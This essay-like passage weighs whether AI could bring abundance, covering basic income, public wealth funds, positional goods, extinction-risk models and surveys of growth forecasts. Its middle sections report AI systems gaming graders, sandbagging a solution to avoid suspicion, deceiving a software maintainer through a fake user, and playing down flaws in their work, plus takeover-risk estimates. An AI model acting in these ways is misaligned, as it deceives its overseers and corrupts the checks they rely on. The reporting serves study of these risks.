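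The simplest way to share the proceeds is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Paying $12,000 a year to every American adult would cost about $3.1 trillion, roughly a tenth of today's GDP. If the economy grew sevenfold, the same payment would take about 1.4% of GDP. Abundance would therefore make poverty much cheaper to end, provided governments could still collect the tax. But in a country where income averages $2,000, no domestic tax could fund a payment of that size, and the money would have to come from abroad. Recent cuts in foreign funding for HIV programmes show how unreliable such support can be.

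Another approach is to give people a share of the capital. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Norway's public fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed an American fund that would collect 2.5% of large companies' value each year in shares, plus a 2.5% tax on private land, and divide the proceeds among all adults.

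A public stake rises in value with the companies, while a government could cut a basic income in any budget. Ownership also brings shareholder votes, which Trammell and Patel think matter because people who only receive payments would depend on whoever controls the machines. Amodei suspects that a basic income will be only a small part of the answer, and says nobody has yet described the rest well.

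### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Even if these arrangements worked and everyone had a good income, people might still feel short of things, as they did after an earlier prediction of plenty came largely true. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that by 2030 living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high as in 1930, and that people would work about 15 hours a week. By the early 2020s, income per person was between four and five times its 1930 level in Britain and about six times in the United States, but full-time employees in both countries still worked 35 to 40 hours a week.

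The Roots of Progress points out that Keynes thought people would want to work 15 hours a week for their own peace of mind, not because production would require it.

Working hours did fall for several decades, and people also took much of their new leisure in retirement. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 40 years and then spends 20 years retired averages about 27 hours a week over those 60 years. Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this partly to distribution, since the well-off have taken most of the gains from higher productivity since then. Higher wages also mean that workers give up more pay for each hour they take off.

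Keynes himself had seen another possible reason. He distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have, such as hunger, from the desire to be better off than their neighbours. He expected growth to satisfy those needs but admitted that the desire to be better off than others might have no limit.

### What more production can't multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch developed this idea in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the term "positional goods". These are goods that people value partly because others lack them, or that crowding spoils. Standing on tiptoe in a crowd, for example, gives someone a better view only until everyone does it. Similarly, a degree helps someone get a sought-after job only while other applicants don't have one. When incomes rise, people spend more on competing for such goods, but the number who can have them stays the same.

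Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tried to measure how much people care about relative position. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), they asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's public health school to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their possible income to earn more than others.

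Relative position mattered most to respondents for attractiveness and praise from a boss, and least for holidays, where most people simply wanted more. The choices were hypothetical and Harvard is an unusual place, so the exact proportions don't mean much. The difference between goods is more useful, because it suggests that people would welcome many of the things AI might provide, such as free time, even if everyone else got them too.

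Land is plentiful overall but scarce in the places people want most. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. People in cities pay mostly to be near other people, and technology can supply some of that closeness. If faster transport doubled the distance people could travel in half an hour, about four times as much land would lie within half an hour of the centre. But there is only one most beautiful beach, and Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up its price.

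Human attention is limited too. On average, people can't receive more hours of undivided company from others than they give. Even if AI helps everyone write a book, it can't give each book a thousand human readers.

### Why human services grow dearer

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen found another reason why some things stay expensive. In *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966), they observed that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when the composer wrote it, while factories now produce far more per worker.

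Suppose a factory worker makes ten cups an hour, and an hour's violin lesson costs the same as ten cups. Better machines then let the worker make 100 cups an hour, and factory wages, measured in cups, rise tenfold. The violin teacher could work in the factory instead, so the price of a lesson has to rise to about 100 cups to keep her teaching, even though her lessons are no better than before.

The higher price doesn't put lessons out of the factory worker's reach, since an hour's pay bought one before and still does. Baumol stressed that a society in which some kinds of work become more productive, and none become less so, can afford more of everything, including concerts and nursing. But the price rise is a problem for people whose wages don't keep up, and for governments that have to raise taxes to pay for schools and hospitals.

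AI could break the pattern by giving the lessons itself. Many pupils would be happy with that, and for them teaching would become as cheap as computing. Others would insist on a human teacher, as many people would probably insist on a human priest or nurse at a deathbed. The price of these services would depend on wages elsewhere. If machines did most other jobs, many people might compete to give violin lessons, and the price could fall.

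The preference for having a human do some work is therefore also a source of income for people who own no capital. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income could even rise if some important services still needed people.

### How much rivalry matters

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology has solved practically every problem it can, and asks what people would still want. Virtual reality could supply many experiences that are scarce today. A million people could each have a convincing copy of the same empty beach. A copy would satisfy someone who wanted the view, but anyone who wanted the real beach, or the status of owning it, would still have to outbid other buyers.

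Bostrom also thinks new kinds of goods could give people reasons to want more money even when they are so rich that today's goods would add little to their lives. If each further payment bought another healthy year of life, even a very rich person might keep working. Time and resources would then still be scarce in the economist's sense. But one person could gain a year without anyone else losing one, so better technology could eventually make such goods cheap too.

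People can also create new competitions. Thousands of sports, games and crafts give far more people a chance to be good at something their friends admire than a single ranking with one winner would. Some rivalry would remain, since some contests will always carry more prestige than others.

Losing a rivalry is also much less serious than going hungry. If everyone had enough food, a decent home and good medical care, most of what people ordinarily mean by scarcity would be over, even if some people still envied a neighbour's sea view.

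Rivalry and want are harder to separate when people need a positional good to live decently. A family may pay half its income for a small flat because jobs and good schools are nearby and richer households want to live there too. Building more flats helps, but only a limited number of homes can be close to the best jobs. Machines that did most of the work could relieve this pressure, because a family with an income that didn't depend on a job would no longer have to live near an employer.

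## The condition that the machines stay under control

Taxes, public funds and basic incomes can share out what machines produce only if people still decide what the machines do. Good made his conclusion depend on this. An ultraintelligent machine with its own goals might invent faster than any person and build factories across the land, but those factories would not necessarily make food or houses.

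Good later lost confidence that people would keep control. His 1965 paper began with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. According to Barrat, Good wrote in a biographical note for an award in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the note out at the ceremony, but Barrat got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant.

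Good's reason still applies, although he died in 2009, before modern AI, and a few sentences in a biography make a weak argument. Companies or countries that fear losing a race have less time to make each machine safe, even if all of them would rather go slowly.

Some abundance might be possible even if Good's condition isn't met. Tools like AlphaFold, which have no plans of their own, could speed up parts of science without any danger of taking over, though such narrow tools are unlikely to do all of research. A machine beyond human control might also treat people well, but if people relied on that and were wrong, they could do nothing about it.

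### Decisions at the old speed

Even machines that obey people could produce dangerous inventions faster than people can decide what to do about them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. Nuclear fission is then discovered only about 200 days before the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a course "filled with far more risks".

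Faster progress is a problem because technology can speed up while people can't. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of ordinary technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. The American drug regulator must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held the one on Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

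The missile crisis is a slightly misleading example, because faster research would not make ships cross the Atlantic sooner, so a single crisis might last as long as before. But if new weapons arrived ten times as often, governments might face several crises at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall, and they think AI advisers could help people make better decisions.

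Charles Jones's weak links are another reason AI's harms could come before its benefits, since breaking one link can stop a whole chain. The abstract of his *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of an AI system that is superhuman at software engineering. Even unlimited free software would make a country only slightly richer, but a criminal could use such a system to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An AI system far too limited to bring abundance could therefore still be very dangerous.

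### How much risk would growth be worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. The working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), sets out the calculation. Suppose AI raises economic growth to a rate g of 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a probability δ (delta) that everyone dies. A person's utility, or wellbeing, in a year depends on consumption c:

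u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ)

Death has a utility of zero. The constant ū measures how good it is to be alive, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + ln c, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit.

If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become. If γ is 2 and today's average American consumption is set at 1, Jones's figures make ū equal to 7 and today's utility equal to 6. A century of 2% growth would multiply consumption by about seven and raise utility to 6.86, while infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. A compressed century would therefore provide most of the utility that higher consumption could ever add.

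Using the AI for another year puts u(c) at risk with probability δ and raises consumption by the fraction g. It is worthwhile as long as:

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) < g ÷ δ

Here u′(c) is the utility gained from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans, because they value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

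If δ is 1%, the right side is 10, so people should accept the risk until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. With γ at 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction reaches 33%. With γ at 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the chance of extinction has reached 4%. If δ is 2%, the right side is 5. People already value a year of life at six times their consumption, so they should not use the AI at all. Jones says the two values of δ are "completely made up".

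In a second version of the model, people take the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. Otherwise the economy grows at 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. This table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking:

| What the AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
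| Growth of 10% and lives of 200 years | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Longer lives change the answer because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, and a death rate of 1% adds another 1%. At a total of 2%, the future is worth 50 years of present wellbeing (1 ÷ 0.02). Halving the death rate raises that to 67 years (1 ÷ 0.015). A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so longer lives alone would justify a 25% risk.

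These discount rates give future generations little weight. When Jones discounts the future much less and assumes infinite consumption with γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but rises to 91% if they double. The 91% figure is so high partly because the population grows faster forever when deaths fall and the birth rate stays the same. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50%. Governments can't base policy on results this sensitive to the assumptions, and Jones doesn't offer them for that purpose.

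The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many would think it much worse. And it leaves open who should decide whether to take a risk that everyone would share. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and so would accept the 2% yearly risk that the average American should refuse.

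The first calculation leaves out spending on safety, which Jones considers separately. In slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for 20 years, even if people cared nothing about future generations. This calculation assumes that the spending would work. Jones also points out that AI companies don't bear the risks they impose on everyone else, which gives them a reason to spend too little.

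### Models that please their grader

Nobody can measure δ, but researchers can test whether today's AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended. Companies train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model that tries to be helpful and one that only tries to get a high score behave the same way as long as the grader rewards helpfulness.

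*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of its training and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

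The team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes the test. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. These are the shares that broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
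| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it predicted would score well. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can train a model to tailor its behavior to its grader. But the versions came from a training run without safety training, so they were not the o3 that people used. Most of the tests also involved writing code.

Newer models show some related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where nobody had mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without obeying it. In a more worrying case, Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

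Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, thinks such problems could soon become catastrophic. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his warning in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that even an American president could not stop them. If development continued as fast as possible, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip". Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but, speaking as a private citizen, later said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

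*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes one of Christiano's examples, which came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site to complete its task, then used a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer that the request was reasonable. This shows that an AI system can deceive people to reach a goal, but not that one could overpower a government. Christiano's probabilities are his own judgement.

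If takeover meant extinction, a 50% chance of it would be far above the limits in Jones's model for γ of 2 or 3, even if people lived 200 years. But Christiano says only that many people would be "reasonably likely" to die, so the 50% isn't directly comparable with Jones's limits.

### Convincing but false results

AI systems that try to score well rather than do good work could damage science long before any takeover. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely play down problems with their work, or train a model on the questions that will be used to test it, to get a better score. In mathematics, a proof checker rejects a false proof however convincing it sounds, but biologists have no such program to check an AI system's explanation of a disease.

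Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system proposes 1,000 explanations, of which 100 are right. Reviewers approve 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, so laboratories test 180 explanations to find 90 true ones, or two experiments for each. If training the system on the reviewers' approval makes its wrong explanations more persuasive, and reviewers approve half of them, the laboratories have to test 540 explanations to find the same 90, or six experiments for each. Where experiments limit the pace of discovery, a more persuasive AI system could therefore slow it down.

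Human scientists also have reasons to make weak results look strong, and science has progressed anyway, because false results eventually fail when other people rely on them. Developers could reward AI systems only for findings that independent laboratories had reproduced. That would be safer, but training would be very slow if each finding took two years to check.

Research on controlling AI has the same problem. Good's condition was that the machine would tell people how to keep it under control, and Christiano has a similar hope. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, so AI systems may have to find the answer. A system that optimized only for approval might produce a plan that looked sound to its human reviewers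 but didn't work.

### The cost of waiting

Optimists think people can solve these problems in time. Amodei, who takes the dangers seriously, believes the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. Some optimists point to how today's models behave. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), also from Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice. This behavior is real evidence for the optimists' view, since billions of conversations could have gone worse, but a model that behaved well only to please a grader would also seem nice.

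They also argue that delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could halve the death rate, as in Jones's example, each year of delay would mean about 30 million more deaths. That estimate is probably too high for the first years, because new treatments take so long to reach patients, but the true number could still be many millions.

Jones's table compares using AI now with never using it. On that comparison, a risk of more than 25% is acceptable in return for much longer lives, which seems to support the optimists. But if people could wait a year and then use a safer version, they would lose only that year's benefits. The thirty million lives lost by waiting are about 0.4% of the world's population, so waiting would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Counting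 future generations would make the necessary reduction smaller.

Some people fear that a pause in AI development would never end. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) compares them to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say, and that too little regulation would do far more harm than too much.

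Whether a delay would reduce the risk depends on how people use the time. Safety researchers may need more capable models to study, and a less careful rival could catch up, as Good feared. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, which he thinks might take six to twelve months. Otherwise, he argues, if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and keep going. He admits that few people share his view.

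## What economists and AI researchers forecast

Several teams have collected forecasts of growth and scientific progress from hundreds of people. Even if AI becomes extremely capable, most economists expect it to raise growth by about a percentage point, while many AI researchers expect far more.

### Estimates since 2024

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity over ten years. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks, and that using it would be profitable in 23% of those within the decade. In these tasks, AI would save 27% of labour costs, and labour makes up 57% of the total cost. Multiplying the four numbers gives about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 points a year.

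Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used figures from other studies in a similar calculation the same year and got about 0.7 points a year, ten times as much. They expected the gain to be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas. Both estimates cover the gains from doing existing work more cheaply, so they leave out the faster research that the last invention argument depends on.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same 20% and 57% but changes two other inputs. It assumes that AI is now cheap enough to be profitable in all of the affected tasks, and it replaces the 27% saving with a 175% rise in productivity, projected from experiments with professionals. These changes raise the estimated gain to about 20% over ten years. That looks too high even on the paper's own assumptions, because someone who becomes 2.75 times as productive saves 64% of the time a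 task takes, not 175%. Using 64% gives about 7%, close to Aghion and Bunel's figure.

People in the AI industry have predicted much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite Amodei, who suggested 10% to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted that growth could reach 30% or more. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), forecasts differ this much mainly because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly any job, and most economists don't. Asking both groups to forecast growth under the same assumptions about what AI can do could test this explanation.

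### When both groups assume the same AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

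Respondents forecast average annual growth in American GDP for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They first gave their overall expectations, then assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, at no greater cost. Autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. These are the median forecasts:

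| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid AI, 2025–2029 | Rapid AI, 2045–2049 | Typical 80% range for rapid AI, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

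The gap between economists' and AI experts' forecasts for the late 2040s grew from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points when both groups assumed powerful AI would arrive. If they disagreed only about how soon it would arrive, the gap should have shrunk.

Even the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% a year is less than a quarter of the 22% needed for a compressed century of income growth. In the rapid scenario, both groups' median forecast for total factor productivity growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% a year, a fifth of what a compressed century requires. The AI experts may therefore expect their extra growth to come mostly from building more machines rather than from faster invention.

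Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029. Disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounted for only 0.3% of the variance, compared with 16.1% for disagreement about how AI at a given level would affect growth. The rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues conclude that Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, was wrong to argue in 2025 that the dispute was mainly about AI progress.

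The 0.3% is small partly because most of these economists thought rapid progress would raise growth by only about one percentage point. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If that scenario raises growth by one point, increasing its probability from 6.7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to the overall growth forecast. For someone who expected rapid AI to bring 30% growth, the same increase would add almost four points. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have had different kinds of AI in mind when they judged the same scenario. The survey is good evidence about the economists in the sample, but it doesn't establish why they disagree with Amodei or Aschenbrenner.

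Economists explained their modest forecasts by citing the slow spread of electricity and computers, ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth of 10% or more because none ever has. The respondents with the highest forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh such obstacles, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

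A shorter poll found similarly mixed views. In late 2025 the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center asked panels of prominent economists whether AI would bring "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. The center's *AI and Growth* reports that, with answers weighted by each economist's confidence, 46% of the American panel agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. The European panel's answers were almost the same.

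The poll did not define "substantial". Olivier Blanchard, who agreed, thought productivity growth would more likely than not rise by at least 0.5 percentage points. An economist could therefore agree with the statement while expecting far less than a compressed century.

### Forecasts of faster science and better health

In 2016 and 2022, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a question much closer to the compressed century. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, how likely was it that technological progress worldwide would then speed up dramatically, "e.g. by a factor of ten"? In both surveys, the median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

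These answers are far more optimistic than the economists' forecasts, but they also rest on a stronger assumption. Grace's survey assumed machines that could do *every* task, while the economists' rapid scenario assumed AI that surpassed people at *most* tasks. In the models with bottlenecks, the last few tasks can hold back the whole economy, so an economist could consistently expect 3.5% growth if AI surpasses people at most tasks and explosive growth if it can do them all.

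Some forecasters expect explosive economic growth. Barnett, in *GDP growth to exceed 30% 15 years post HLAI*, asked Metaculus users whether world output would grow by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. By October 2024, 165 people had answered, and their combined forecast was a 57% chance that it would.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Nearly all were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural result of automating AI research, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies. Interviews like these are better for understanding people's reasons than for estimating how common each view is.

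The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. In June and July 2026 it asked about the benefits of rapid AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives these median expert forecasts:

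- Advanced economies would grow by 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Developing economies would grow by about 6%, close to their pace in the 2000s.
- American life expectancy would reach 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if AI progress was slow. It is now 79.
- Tuberculosis, HIV and malaria would kill 500,000 people in 2050, compared with 1.65 million if progress was slow. They killed about 2.5 million in 2023.

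These would be great improvements, but they are much smaller and slower than those Amodei hopes for within a decade of powerful AI. Many panel members doubted that new treatments would do the most to save lives from the three diseases, because poverty and weak health systems keep existing treatments from patients. They also expected average life satisfaction to stay almost flat.

### How accurate have past forecasts been?

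In his 1965 paper, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have more often been too cautious than too optimistic, especially in mathematics. Experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Clay Institute's seven prize problems by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. This happened in 2026. Events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen, so this result alone doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable, but there are other examples of forecasts that were too cautious.

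In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. In spring 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before that survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

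The best comparison of forecasts with results comes from a tournament the institute held in 2022. In 2025, it found that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated progress on three AI tests, including one in mathematics. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists had given it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. But the same forecasters had been too optimistic about hydrogen fuel and carbon capture, which depend on building expensive equipment.

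Nobody can yet check the forecasts of economic growth with very capable AI, because the earliest are for 2030. Underestimating AI's ability in mathematics is a reason to doubt the 14% chance economists gave to rapid progress. It is weaker evidence that they underestimated growth, especially in forecasts that already assume AI will surpass people at most tasks. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that in Grace's surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2047 in 2023.

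### How the question and the sample affect the answer

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view about either date.

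Forecasts also depend on a question's exact conditions. The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the median forecast from only 17 people was December 2035. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis might not count, because Alpöge suggested the starting idea.

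The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would say so could answer 23% while thinking that rapid progress was very unlikely. Readers noticed the error and the institute later corrected its wording, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

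Few of the experts invited to these studies take part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147 (3%) completed the survey. The final 69 economists were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of very well-known economists. Adjusting for experience and location made little difference, but it can't correct for how interested people were in AI. Field and colleagues found some of their interviewees by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", so their sample probably includes more people who take these ideas seriously.

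Forecasting something without precedent is also hard to do consistently. Karger and colleagues had to exclude about 16% of economists and 40% of the public from their analysis of disagreement about growth in the late 2040s, because the uncertainty in those respondents' overall forecasts didn't fit with their forecasts for rapid AI. The statistical method may have caused some of these mismatches. The survey website also displayed past growth prominently, which may have encouraged respondents to keep their forecasts close to it.

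Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence about which growth model is right, because most forecasters rely on the same few models and the same history. An economist who forecasts 3.5% growth because electricity spread slowly is not adding new evidence about AI. The surveys are more useful for showing how uncertain economists are. Assuming rapid AI progress, their typical range for the late 2040s ran from 1% growth, which would double the economy in about 70 years, to 7%, which would double it in about ten.
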